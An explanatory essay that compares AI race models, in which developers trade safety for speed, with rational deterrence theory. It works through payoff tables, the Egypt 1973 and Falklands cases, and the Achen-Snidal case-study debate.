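# Do AI race models survive the critiques aimed at rational deterrence theory?

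## What do rational deterrence theory and AI race models claim?

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade an opponent to leave things as they are. Rational deterrence theory, largely a product of the Cold War, explains when such threats prevent attacks between states. It treats a state as a single calculating actor that attacks only if it expects to do better than by holding back. AI race models are formal models in which companies or states compete to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and can go faster by taking less care over safety. They are more recent, and an early one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, dates from 2013.

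From the 1970s on, historians of crises and political psychologists collected evidence that leaders do not behave as deterrence theory assumes. The theory's defenders responded, notably in a 1989 symposium in the journal *World Politics*. Some of the criticisms apply to any model of rational rivals, including AI race models, while others depend on features specific to military crises. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of how both deterrence theory and AI race models work.

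### Deterrence as a decision

*Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (Vick, 1983) traces the idea of deterrence to Thucydides, who describes an envoy from Corcyra promising Athens that an alliance will make its enemies think twice. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the purpose of armed forces must change from winning wars to averting them. By about 1960, deterrence was conventional wisdom among American officials and scholars, although Vick says it lacked empirical grounding.

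In its simplest form the theory concerns two decisions, which Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, sets out in order. A challenger decides whether to attack; if it does, a defender decides whether to fight. Let G be the challenger's gain from an attack that meets no resistance, C its cost if the defender resists, and p the probability of resistance. Count the status quo as zero. An attack is then worth, on average,

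(1 − p) × G − p × C

and the challenger holds back when this is less than zero, which is the same as saying

p > G / (G + C).

If a challenger gains G = 10 from an unresisted attack and loses C = 40 from a resisted one, it attacks when it puts the chance of resistance below 10/50, or 0.2. At 0.1, it expects 9 − 4 = 5 from attacking, so it attacks, while at 0.3 it expects 7 − 12 = −5 and doesn't attack.

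The probability p is the challenger's own estimate. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal, 1989) states that the condition concerns the *subjective* expected value of attacking. A threat is more credible the higher the challenger estimates p to be, so a defender can strengthen deterrence either by making a fight more damaging to the challenger or by making its own willingness to fight more believable.

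Setting the value of the status quo at zero is convenient, but it can hide how that value affects the threshold. If the status quo is worth S to the challenger, the threshold becomes (G − S)/(G + C). If the challenger finds the status quo intolerable, say S = −10, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the defender's threat must be twice as believable to deter it. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, criticises earlier deterrence theorists for overlooking this variable.

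Vick warns that the numbers in such examples are arbitrary and that leaders do not make these calculations. As C grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, so any chance of retaliation ought to be enough to deter. Vick doubts this because experimental psychologists have found that most people treat a tiny probability of a terrible event as zero, as when people who dread death still board aeroplanes. The same doubt applies to any argument that a small chance of an AI catastrophe should restrain a developer because the catastrophe would be so large.

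Three terms describe what a deterrent threat is for. General deterrence prevents a challenge from arising. Morgan (2009), in *General deterrence*, applies the term to opponents at least one of whom would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose. Immediate deterrence uses a threat issued during a crisis to stop an attack after a challenge has been made, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Extended deterrence protects a third party, as when the United States sent forces to the Gulf in 1990 to deter an attack on Saudi Arabia. A threat can be both extended and immediate. Immediate deterrence becomes necessary only where general deterrence has already failed (Quackenbush, 2010, *Deterrence theory*), so where general deterrence works, historians have no crisis to study.

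### Equilibrium and three games

The inequality represents the defender only as a number, p, whereas game theory lets both sides choose. Each player is a unitary actor, meaning a state or company that the modeller treats as one decision maker with one set of goals. Each is also rational, but only in the sense Quackenbush calls instrumental. Given two options, it chooses the one that leads to the outcome it prefers, and it does not matter how carefully it deliberated or where its preferences came from.

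A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The tables below show three standard games between two AI developers, A and B. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first. An asterisk marks each Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
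| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 * |

If the prize for leading in AI is large enough, each of two developers does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had both been cautious. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes this view to people who urge the United States to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans across all cognitive work. The paper argues that the view is wrong.

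| Chicken | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 * |
| A races | 4, 2 * | 1, 1 |

In this game, each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst when neither does. An AI race would fit it if two reckless developers made disaster so likely that each would rather come second than race too.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 * | 1, 3 |
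| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 * |

The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. An AI race would be a stag hunt if both developers preferred shared caution to every other outcome, but each would race if it expected the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the contest between the United States and China over superintelligence as this kind of game, which it calls a "trust dilemma".

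Whether reassurance can stop a race depends on which payoff table is right. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer that fully trusts its rival to be careful still gains by racing. One rivalry may also contain several games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

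Even when the payoffs are fixed, the prediction can depend on what counts as an equilibrium. In a deterrence example from Quackenbush, a defender would rather concede than fight but has announced that it will fight. If the announcement keeps the challenger from attacking, neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so peace is a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, requires every player to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. It rules out the peaceful equilibrium because the defender would concede if attacked, and leaves only the equilibrium in which the challenger attacks and the defender concedes.

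Modellers therefore often put more weight on comparative statics, a model's predictions of how the outcome shifts when one condition changes. In the deterrence example, doubling C from 40 to 80 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.11, and doubling G to 20 raises it to about 0.33. An outsider can sometimes tell that a conquest has become worth more to a government, even though nobody can measure how much it is worth.

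### What an AI race model claims

According to AI race models, developers who each pursue their own interest can, under certain conditions, end up less safe than any of them wants. This is usually called a race to the bottom. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is a recent example. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero to full speed, while a safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard of catastrophe, which would end their profits. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. Firms can race, or they can pace, which means deliberately holding capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. When the hazard is low, racing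 is an equilibrium and pacing is not. When it is high, the reverse is true, and in between either can occur. Faster safety progress favours pacing, while a longer delay before rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain. A model of this kind therefore does not imply that developers must race.

### How close the comparison is

Both fields assume a few rational actors, each of whom must guess what the others will do. In both, the outcome that matters most is rare and catastrophic. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and no AI disaster of the kind in the models has occurred, so theorists have to assume values for the most important numbers. The fields are also linked through Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, from whom Fudenberg and Koh take the point that rivals may restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding a bad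 outcome.

The algebra also carries over to AI races, up to a point. Let G now be a developer's gain from getting ahead safely, C its loss in a disaster, and p the chance that its haste causes one. With the earlier numbers, the developer holds back when p exceeds 0.2. If it expects that holding back would let a rival take the lead, and values that outcome at −10, the threshold doubles to 0.4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same reasoning in words, suggesting that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

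But this assumes that the rival would take the lead safely. If the rival would run the same risk p, the expected loss p × C is the same whether or not the developer races, so it cancels out of the comparison and the developer races however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model of the AGI race on a cancellation of this kind. The loss doesn't cancel in the simple deterrence model, because the challenger can avoid a fight by not attacking, whereas an AI developer that holds back may still suffer the disaster.

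The comparison is loose in other ways. Deterrence is about threats, while race models are about care and speed, and in most of them nobody threatens anyone. (There are exceptions: Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain restraint between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres, which would be deterrence in the ordinary sense.)

The players often differ as well. Fudenberg and Koh have profit-maximising firms in mind, though they think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that choose between racing and a moratorium. In the exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races emerged between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states directly. This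 matters because a government can sometimes curb a race to the bottom among companies on its own territory, but governments have no comparable authority above them.

Scholars of deterrence can at least compare about a century of international crises and ask why one threat worked and another failed, though they have disagreed about how to classify nearly every crisis. The AI race is a single case that is still going on, so researchers have no finished AI race to compare it with.

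Five criticisms of deterrence theory are worth putting to AI race models:

- Misperception. Leaders act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's aims, abilities or resolve. Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, adds that a rational theory takes actors' beliefs and values as given, so only empirical work can supply them. In an AI race the belief that matters may simply be that the other side is racing.
- Domestic politics. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, list freedom from domestic constraints among the assumptions that case studies contradict. AI companies have boards, investors and staff who may want different things.
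- Untestability. To show that an act was irrational, one would have to prove that the actor knowingly chose against its own preferences. Quackenbush thinks this immensely difficult, if not impossible, and gives it as the reason why theorists assume rationality. Critics can reply that an assumption nobody can check protects a theory from its failures.
- Selection of cases. States choose which crises to enter, and Fearon argues that the choice distorts what a sample of crises seems to show about threats. Developers likewise choose whether to join a race, and which rivals to treat as competitors.
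- Models that can yield any result. Zagare complains that from the premises of classical deterrence theory "anything and its opposite can be deduced". A modeller of AI races who is free to choose among the three tables above can get universal racing, one racer, or none.

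## What did studies of real crises find against deterrence theory?

Critics of deterrence theory studied real crises to see whether leaders had reasoned as the theory assumes. They were criticizing what Jervis calls the "second wave" of the theory, which Schelling and others developed in the late 1950s and 1960s. Schelling and the others used many historical examples, but the critics complained, as Achen and Snidal describe it, that it is dangerously easy to make a past decision look rational when one already has a theory of why it should be. Studying single crises closely was a way to guard against this.

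### Four books and their cases

Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) covers eleven episodes from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. George and Smoke chose cases in which the United States tried, or might have tried, to deter a move against an ally or a neutral state. In every case they asked what the challenger wanted, how it judged the American commitment, and what options it saw.

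Studies of real crises found that challengers seldom faced a plain choice between attacking and doing nothing. A challenger that saw no American commitment might try to seize its objective in a single move. If it was unsure, it might make a small, reversible move and watch the response. Even a clear commitment left room for slow pressure that the defender would find awkward to answer with force. Each option has its own gains, drawbacks and chance of resistance, so a threat that deters one can leave another open. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, added that a search for a single law of failure is unlikely to succeed because deterrence fails through several causal paths. They also stressed how badly the challenger wants change and how much time it has to achieve it. Strong motivation can sometimes make up for military weakness.

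In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis chose instructive examples from diplomatic history, rather than using a fixed sample, and discussed them alongside laboratory findings in psychology. The book can therefore show that leaders make a certain error and suggest why, but it can't show how often they make it.

Richard Ned Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981) studies twenty-six crises between 1898 and 1967. Lebow wanted acute crises, in which leaders saw a real danger of war, so he left out the 1958 clash over the Chinese island of Quemoy, which George and Smoke had included. Thirteen of his crises were cases of brinkmanship, in which a state knowingly challenges another state's commitment, hoping the defender will back down. If deterrence theory is right, states should mainly challenge commitments that look weak. Lebow concluded that many challengers had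 little good reason to expect the defender to yield. The challengers tended to face trouble at home or a worsening position abroad.

*Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), by Jervis, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, collects essays on a handful of cases, including the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the 1982 war over the Falkland Islands. Most of the cases are conspicuous failures of deterrence, and whether a set of failures can refute the theory is a separate question.

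The critics disagreed about how much was wrong with deterrence. George and Smoke thought it was a useful strategy that governments often applied badly or in the wrong place. In a later essay, Lebow called it seriously flawed "by its very nature" and doubted that any reformulation would bring the theory closer to what leaders do.

### How leaders misread a rival

The misperception that Jervis documents most fully comes from fitting new evidence to old beliefs. Most new evidence about a rival is ambiguous, because troop movements can be exercises and speeches can be bluster. A leader interprets it to fit the view he already holds of the rival, then counts it as further support for that view.

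Jervis points out that some of this is reasonable, since nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without expectations. The problem is failing to let contrary evidence add up. Suppose a government puts the chance of attack by its neighbour at 0.1, then receives three independent warnings, each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, the odds of attack rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of about 0.47. If the government explains away each warning as it arrives, its estimate stays at 0.1.

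Unlike that error, wishful thinking under pressure, which psychologists call motivated bias, comes from the leader's own needs. A leader who has only bad options chooses to challenge a rival as the least bad one. The thought that this may end in disaster is painful, so he looks for reasons to think the rival will give way, avoids people who doubt it and plays down warnings. Lebow drew on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who had described this pattern in people facing many kinds of stressful decisions.

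One of his examples is India's policy on its disputed border with China in 1961 and 1962. Under heavy pressure from parliament and the press, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's government set up small outposts in territory that China also claimed and persuaded itself that China would not respond with force. China warned repeatedly, then attacked in October 1962 and routed the Indian army. Jervis also uses the Nehru case, but only as a simplified illustration, and he says he is ignoring its complexities and ambiguities.

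Another error occurs when a state that knows its own intentions are peaceful assumes that its rival knows this too. If the rival arms, the state believes it has given no cause for fear, so it concludes that the rival is planning aggression and arms in response. The rival reasons and responds in the same way. Jervis called this the spiral model and contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which wars come from aggressors who doubt the defender's resolve. He thought each model was right about some conflicts. But they call for opposite policies, because a threat that restrains an expansionist state will alarm a frightened one. A government can use deterrence theory to decide how to deal with an aggressor, but the theory is of little help in finding out whether it faces one.

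### When doing nothing costs more

Lebow and Stein describe challengers who act from need, whereas deterrence theorists had mostly pictured opportunists looking for a weak spot. The challenger's government is weak at home, perhaps because the economy is failing or a national grievance has gone unanswered for years. Its leaders come to believe they will lose office, or worse, if nothing changes. They see a challenge abroad as a way out, and the losses from a war seem distant and uncertain compared with the losses from doing nothing.

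Lebow proposed as a general principle that policy makers are probably "inordinately influenced by immediate and predictable costs". This conflicts with the assumption that states are unitary actors, because a war that is bad for a country may still be a good gamble for its leaders.

A challenger in great enough need will attack even if it is certain that the defender will fight, so making the threat more believable won't deter it. With the earlier figures of G = 10 and C = 40, this happens once S, the value of the status quo, drops below −40, because the threshold probability below which the challenger attacks then rises above 1.

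### Egypt and Israel, 1973

Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the 1967 war. By 1973 Israel had the stronger air force, and Egypt's leaders expected it to resist if their troops crossed the Suez Canal. With the status quo set at zero, the simple theory implies that Egypt should not have attacked, because resistance was all but certain and defeat was likely. Egypt still attacked, together with Syria, on 6 October.

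Stein's chapter on Cairo looks at five occasions between 1969 and 1973 when Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force. This design is better than a study of the war alone because it includes times when they held back. She found that President Anwar Sadat and his colleagues were right about the main military question in 1973, since they knew that Israel was stronger. But they thought far more about their own situation than about Israel's interests or likely reaction. The occupation of Sinai was a constant humiliation, and keeping a large army mobilised was straining the economy. Sadat had promised that 1971 would be the year of decision, and it had passed without one. Improving relations between the United States and the Soviet Union threatened to make the situation permanent.

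Egypt's leaders therefore looked for a war that Egypt was strong enough to fight. In October 1972 Sadat told his commanders to prepare a limited attack, and dismissed the war minister, who opposed it. They planned to cross the canal, take a strip of the east bank within range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, and hold it until the great powers intervened. The missiles would reduce Israel's main advantage, its air force. Stein and others call this "designing around" a deterrent.

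In the model's terms, Sadat faced a very low S and found a way to reduce C. If the status quo is worth −20 and a limited war is worth −15 even when the other side resists, war is the better choice at any probability of resistance. In Stein's account, then, Egypt's leaders chose war mainly because inaction was so bad. They also made some misjudgements, above all in 1969, when they began a war of attrition along the canal without foreseeing that Israel would bomb deep inside Egypt. Stein's evidence comes largely from what participants wrote and said afterwards, and Achen and Snidal think scholars should discount leaders' accounts of their own reasoning much more heavily than common sense would suggest.

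Her companion chapter on Jerusalem is about how Israelis fitted evidence to their beliefs. Israeli intelligence worked from an assumption that Israelis came to call "the concept". The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* describes it as the belief that Egypt would not start a war it was certain to lose. Analysts saw the build-up along the canal but took it for an exercise. In May 1973 Israel had called up some reserves after similar alarms, and no attack had come, which strengthened the sceptics' case. Israel hardly attempted immediate deterrence because, until the last hours, its leaders saw no challenge to answer.

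American officials made much the same mistake. Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers in 1972, and his envoy Hafez Ismail warned that war would follow if diplomacy made no progress. According to the diplomat Martin Indyk, cited in the Cairo Review article, Henry Kissinger thought Sadat a "buffoon" who would only end up worse off if he used force. Quandt (2023), who was on the staff of the US National Security Council during the war, writes that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to consider a political alternative because she was convinced that Israel could easily beat Egypt if deterrence failed. This confidence removed a reason to address the grievance that was making Israel's threat ineffective.

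The concept was itself an application of deterrence theory. It predicted that Egypt would hold back because of its likely losses, but didn't account for how much Sadat valued the status quo.

It is debatable whether the 1973 war was simply a failure of deterrence. Israel's strength did not prevent the attack, but it limited the Egyptian plan to a narrow strip of desert. *McNair Paper Number 45* (1995), a study from the US National Defense University, reexamines Stein's reading of Egypt and asks whether "designing around" should count as a success or a failure of deterrence.

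### The Falkland Islands, 1982

Britain had held the Falklands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, since 1833. Argentina's military junta seized them on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands by 14 June. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta, lost power within days.

Here the theory would predict an attack if the junta had reason to think Britain would not fight, and it had some. Britain kept only a small party of marines on the islands and had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the only naval ship regularly in the area. Britain was cutting its budget, but the junta took the planned withdrawal as a sign of fading interest. Lebow treats such misread signals as a practical weakness of deterrence, since a government often cannot tell how people who see the world differently will interpret its actions.

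The junta believed that Britain would protest and then negotiate, and that the United States would stay neutral. In Lebow's account, it believed this largely because it needed to. The economy was in deep trouble, the regime was unpopular, and years of talks on sovereignty had produced nothing. Recovering the islands would unite the country. Lebow's explanation is therefore one of motivated bias, in which the junta's weakness at home shaped its estimate of how Britain would respond.

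Lebow found the same bias in London. Parliament would not accept a transfer of sovereignty, and the government would not pay for a serious defence of the islands. The only policy left was to keep talking, which was tolerable only if Argentina would put up with it. So ministers and officials expected any Argentine pressure to build slowly, starting with steps such as cutting the islands' air link.

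Later scholars have disputed both halves of this explanation. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, argue that Argentine civil society was too demobilised to force the junta into a war of distraction, and that the long bargaining after the landing gave both sides time to correct their misperceptions. The second argument is strong, because by late April the junta could see a British fleet coming and still did not withdraw. The mistake about British resolve that may explain the landing therefore can't by itself explain the decision to stay and fight.

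The dates also count against the simplest domestic explanation. A large trade union protest in Buenos Aires on 30 March is often cited as the trigger, but the junta had decided to invade on 26 March, and the navy had been planning since December. Domestic pressure that built up more slowly could still have played a part. In 2012 Argentina declassified documents that include statements by the officers who made the decision, and some scholars read them as contradicting both the distraction and the miscalculation accounts. Of the two cases, the Falklands supports the critics less, though for years it was among the best known.

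### Orme's challenge to the history

In 1987 the political scientist John Orme questioned whether Lebow had his facts right. His article *Deterrence Failures: A Second Look* re-examines crises that Lebow had used and argues that the challengers had better reason to doubt the defender's strength or will than Lebow allowed. If so, these challengers were responding sensibly to weak threats, and deterrence failed where the theory predicts it would. Lebow defended his account in *Deterrence failure revisited* (1987). Achen and Snidal cite Orme's article in their own case against the critics.

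The disagreement is hard to settle because the same facts fit both explanations. The planned withdrawal of *Endurance* was a real sign of weak commitment, but a junta hoping for British weakness would also have seized on it. To show motivated bias, a historian has to establish that the leaders would have judged the evidence differently if they had needed the challenge less. Cases like Egypt's, in which the same government considered an attack several times under changing conditions, come closest to allowing that comparison.

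### Which findings contradict the theory?

Jervis divides the critics' findings into two groups, a division that both sides could accept. Many findings contradict the second-wave theory but are compatible with some other rational theory, because they only fill in the values and beliefs that such a theory leaves open. Others are incompatible with rationality.

Sadat's decision is largely compatible with rational deterrence theory. A model in which he places a low value on the status quo and has the option of a limited war easily explains it, though the decision is strong evidence against the view that military strength and evident resolve are enough to deter. Much of George and Smoke's work is also compatible with the theory. They argue, for example, that a challenger nearly always has to believe it can calculate and control the risks before it will act. Achen and Snidal reply that it is unclear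 how such propositions challenge, or even add to, a model of a unitary rational actor.

Domestic politics counts only partly against deterrence theory. A leader who starts a war to stay in office may be acting rationally in his own interest, but the assumption that the state has one set of goals fails. A modeller can fix this by treating the leader, rather than the state, as the actor, but must then find out what the leader wants.

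Motivated bias does contradict the theory. The expected-value calculation treats the chance of resistance and the value of the status quo as separate quantities, and wanting a change badly is no reason to think resistance less likely. If Lebow is right about Nehru and the junta, they thought resistance less likely because they needed a change more. A defender then loses its main means of deterrence, which is changing the challenger's estimate. An AI race model has the same weakness if it treats a developer's estimate of the risk of disaster as independent of how much the developer wants to lead.

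Failing to learn from evidence also contradicts the theory, at least in versions where actors update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The clearest example in these two wars is Israel's failure, but Israel was the defender. The theory's central claim is about the challenger, and the evidence that the challengers were irrational is weaker. Egypt looks fairly rational in 1973, and the junta's reasoning is still disputed.

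Even the compatible findings matter in practice. If a challenger is driven by need, a government may do better to ease that need than to strengthen its threat. George and Smoke therefore wanted a broader theory of influence that covered promises as well as threats. Lebow and Stein also called for reassurance, but they argued that a theory rebuilt to include all of this would no longer be a theory of deterrence, even if its actors were rational.

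## Can case studies refute a formal theory?

In January 1989 the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal attacked the case-study literature in *World Politics*, which published replies from George and Smoke, Jervis, Lebow and Stein, and George Downs in the same issue. Achen and Snidal found the case-study critics' historical insights impressive, but denied that these insights damaged rational deterrence theory. They objected to how the critics had chosen their cases, to the idea that a list of historical patterns could replace a theory, and to the use of leaders' thoughts as evidence against a model of behaviour.

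### Studying only the crises

A study of crises leaves out the cases where a threat worked so well that no crisis occurred. The table uses invented numbers to show how misleading this can be. Two hundred states each want something a neighbour has. Half face a strong threat and half a weak one.

| Outcome | Strong threat | Weak threat |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 90 | 40 |
| Crisis, but no attack | 5 | 30 |
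| Crisis, then attack | 5 | 30 |

Only 5% of the states facing a strong threat attack, compared with 30% of those facing a weak one. But half of the crises end in an attack whether the threat was strong or weak, so a historian who looks only at crises may conclude that the threat's strength doesn't matter. Achen and Snidal considered the critics' procedures "so biased as to be useless" as tests. Fearon later argued that challengers bias the evidence further by choosing which crises to enter.

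Achen and Snidal preferred samples that include pairs of states at peace. Such a sample will contain many pairs that had no quarrel, but the resulting error is at least in a known direction, because including them makes effects look smaller. Suppose a study finds that sharing a superpower ally lowers the chance of war between two states by 10 percentage points. If half the pairs would never have fought anyway, the whole difference comes from the other half, where the reduction must be 20 points.

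How serious the objection is depends on the claim being tested. To learn how often threats work, or what makes them work, a researcher needs cases in which no attack occurred. But the theory also claims that every challenger that attacked expected to do better by attacking than by holding back. One attack by a challenger that expected to do worse would contradict that claim, and a study of attacks is the right place to look for one. Jervis notes that the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had avoided the selection problem in a similar way, by arguing that social scientists should look only for necessary conditions, though Jervis thought this too limiting. Lebow and Stein appealed to critical cases, which can count heavily for or against a theory, and to process tracing, in which a researcher follows a decision step by step through the records.

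To count Egypt's 1973 attack as a refutation of rational deterrence theory, a historian would have to show that Sadat expected to be worse off for attacking. The attack looks like a critical case because he expected a stronger enemy to resist, but whether he expected to be worse off also depends on how he valued the status quo. The historian has to find out what a leader wanted and believed, which a better sample of cases wouldn't settle.

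### Patterns and theories

Achen and Snidal also denied that the critics had a theory to replace rational deterrence theory. A generalisation such as Galileo's law of falling bodies describes a pattern, while a theory such as Newton's explains it. George and Smoke propose, for example, that deterrence is more likely to succeed if the challenger believes the defender has suitable forces, enough motivation to use them and no political obstacles to doing so. A rational model already implies this, because each of these beliefs raises either p, the challenger's estimate of the chance of resistance, or C, the cost to the challenger if the defender resists.

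George and Smoke replied that the deductive theory contributes very little to an understanding of deterrence as a tool of policy. It has no rules for measuring its terms, so it can't predict the outcome of a particular case. An official needs to know what a particular rival wants and which of that rival's options the threat leaves open. George and Smoke gave up on a single law of deterrence failure and offered conditional generalisations, each covering one type of case. They had also listed thirteen ways in which strategic deterrence between the superpowers differs from deterrence in smaller conflicts.

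A list of patterns is still not a theory, but deterrence theory was also unfinished. Achen and Snidal admitted in a footnote that analysts were still struggling to produce a satisfactory deterrence game in which the challenger is unsure of the defender's preferences. They compared their confidence in the theory's main conclusions to believing Newton's laws before physicists fully understood gravitation. That comparison is too generous, because astronomers had checked Newton's laws against precise measurements of the planets, but nobody had comparable measurements of p or of the value a challenger placed on the status quo.

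Achen and Snidal criticized case studies but called them essential to building theories. Case studies help identify variables worth measuring, suggest patterns for a theory to explain and supply the background knowledge that statistical tests require. A historian can follow any promising lead, which makes the method good at discovery and, in their view, poor at testing. They weren't entirely consistent about this. George and Smoke quoted them as writing that case studies are "essential to the development and testing of social science theory".

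### The as-if defence

Much of the critics' evidence concerned leaders' thoughts, such as what they feared and which warnings they explained away. Achen and Snidal answered with the as-if defence, which holds that a rational model needs only to predict behaviour correctly, whatever goes on in the actors' minds. The economist Milton Friedman, who had made the argument famous, gave the example of an expert billiards player who makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, though he may know no physics. Achen and Snidal disagreed with each other about whether leaders really do anything like an expected-value calculation, but said the theory was consistent with either view.

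Achen and Snidal also doubted the evidence itself. A researcher who compares a rational model with leaders' accounts of what they wanted is testing both the model and the accuracy of the accounts, so if the two don't match, either could be wrong. To show how weak such evidence is, Achen and Snidal wrote a hypothetical reconstruction of President Kennedy's thinking, then warned readers not to take it as support for the theory.

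Jervis thought the comparison with athletes failed. A billiards player takes thousands of shots and sees at once where each ball goes, so practice can bring his shots close to what the equations would give. A head of government makes fewer, far more complicated choices and rarely gets clear feedback. Competition could replace practice if states that chose badly disappeared, as unprofitable firms do. Jervis doubted this too, because useful traits don't automatically appear, useless ones can survive, and much depends on how harsh the competition is. Achen and Snidal also claimed that the theory had influenced policy. Jervis argued that if governments changed their behaviour because of the theory, it can't have explained their behaviour before.

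Lebow and Stein offered a different kind of counterexample. They argued that leaders sometimes do calculate as deterrence theories expect, but then act contrary to the theories' predictions. The as-if defence doesn't help here, because the behaviour itself doesn't fit.

### When every choice looks rational

The as-if defence can also make the theory impossible to refute. A challenger with G = 10 and C = 40 that puts the chance of resistance at 0.9 has an expected value from attacking of 1 − 36 = −35, so with the status quo at zero the theory predicts no attack. If the challenger attacks anyway, a defender of the theory can reply that it must have valued the status quo at less than −35. If it doesn't attack, the defender can say it must have valued the status quo at −35 or more. Either choice counts as rational when the value of the status quo is inferred from the choice itself, so the theory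 rules out neither.

But suppose the same challenger held back when p was 0.9 and attacks a year later, when p is 0.95 and an attack is worth only 0.5 − 38 = −37.5. If G and C are unchanged, no single value of the status quo makes both choices rational. The theorist has to find evidence, apart from the attack itself, that the challenger's position worsened between the two decisions. Stein's comparison of five Egyptian decisions allows this kind of check.

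Economists and psychologists test rational models in a similar way, by looking for choices that are hard to reconcile with any stable preferences. Jervis cites the economist Richard Thaler's example of a man who refuses to sell his wine for $100 a bottle, although he bought it for about $5 a bottle and has never paid more than $35 for any bottle.

Lebow and Stein traced the problem to the assumptions that theorists add to rationality. Deterrence theorists couldn't predict from rationality alone when a state would attack, so they assumed that challengers are instrumentally rational, gamble for gains, face no domestic constraints and can tell whether they are challengers or defenders. Lebow and Stein argued that the case studies contradict these assumptions, and dismissed rational deterrence theories as "poorly specified theories about nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environents".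 They argued that a theorist who calls the leaders rational in view of their real aims has therefore abandoned the theory of deterrence.

Lebow and Stein also complained that the theorists hadn't defined where their theories apply. In May 1967 Egypt's war minister, Shams al-Din Badran, estimated that Egyptian forces could handle the US Sixth Fleet if it intervened for Israel. Lebow and Stein asked whether such reasoning refutes the theory or falls outside it as a kind of pathology. If theorists decide this only after they know the outcome, no case can refute the theory.

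The defence is legitimate when the modeller settles the actors' values and beliefs before looking at the choice to be explained, or keeps them fixed across several choices. The modeller also needs some reason, such as practice or competition, to expect behaviour to end up close to the rational answer. Even then, the defence works better for a model used to predict than for one used to advise. A government that strengthens a threat is trying to change its rival's estimate of p. If the rival's needs determine that estimate, as Lebow argued about the Argentine junta, a model could predict attacks well and still be wrong about whether a clearer threat would prevent one.

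Downs (1989), in *The Rational Deterrence Debate*, argued that each camp needed the other. Rational deterrence theory will not describe the world until theorists deal with biases that only case studies and similar methods can uncover. Psychologists will find it hard to work out what their discoveries imply for strategy without something like formal methods. For example, it isn't obvious what a leader should do if he knows his rival is prone to wishful thinking.

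Some later work has tried to combine the two. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* reworks three standard deterrence games using prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take larger risks to avoid losses. Signorino and Tarar (2006) fitted a formal model to data on past crises and used it to examine individual ones, including the Soviet-Japanese dispute over Manchukuo in 1937 and 1938. Alexander Field, whom *Explaining the Long Peace* cites, however, accepts that real decision makers are too biased to count as rational in the game theorist's sense, and concludes that game theory offers little guidance.

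### Fitting the story to the facts

In the 1990s the argument spread to political science as a whole. *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), by the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, charged that rational choice theorists often fit their explanations to facts they already know. Voting is one of their main examples. If a single vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election and casting it costs the equivalent of $10, a self-interested person should vote only if her preferred result is worth at least $100 million to her. Millions of people vote anyway. Some theorists responded by counting the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty as a benefit, which can explain why people vote but could be adjusted to explain any level of turnout.

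Adding a sense of duty is legitimate in itself, and the explanation becomes testable if researchers measure duty separately, perhaps by survey, and check whether it predicts who votes. Even Achen and Snidal, who were wary of what statesmen say, accepted survey reports of voters' preferences as evidence in tests of rational choice, because they thought strong distortion unlikely in those reports.

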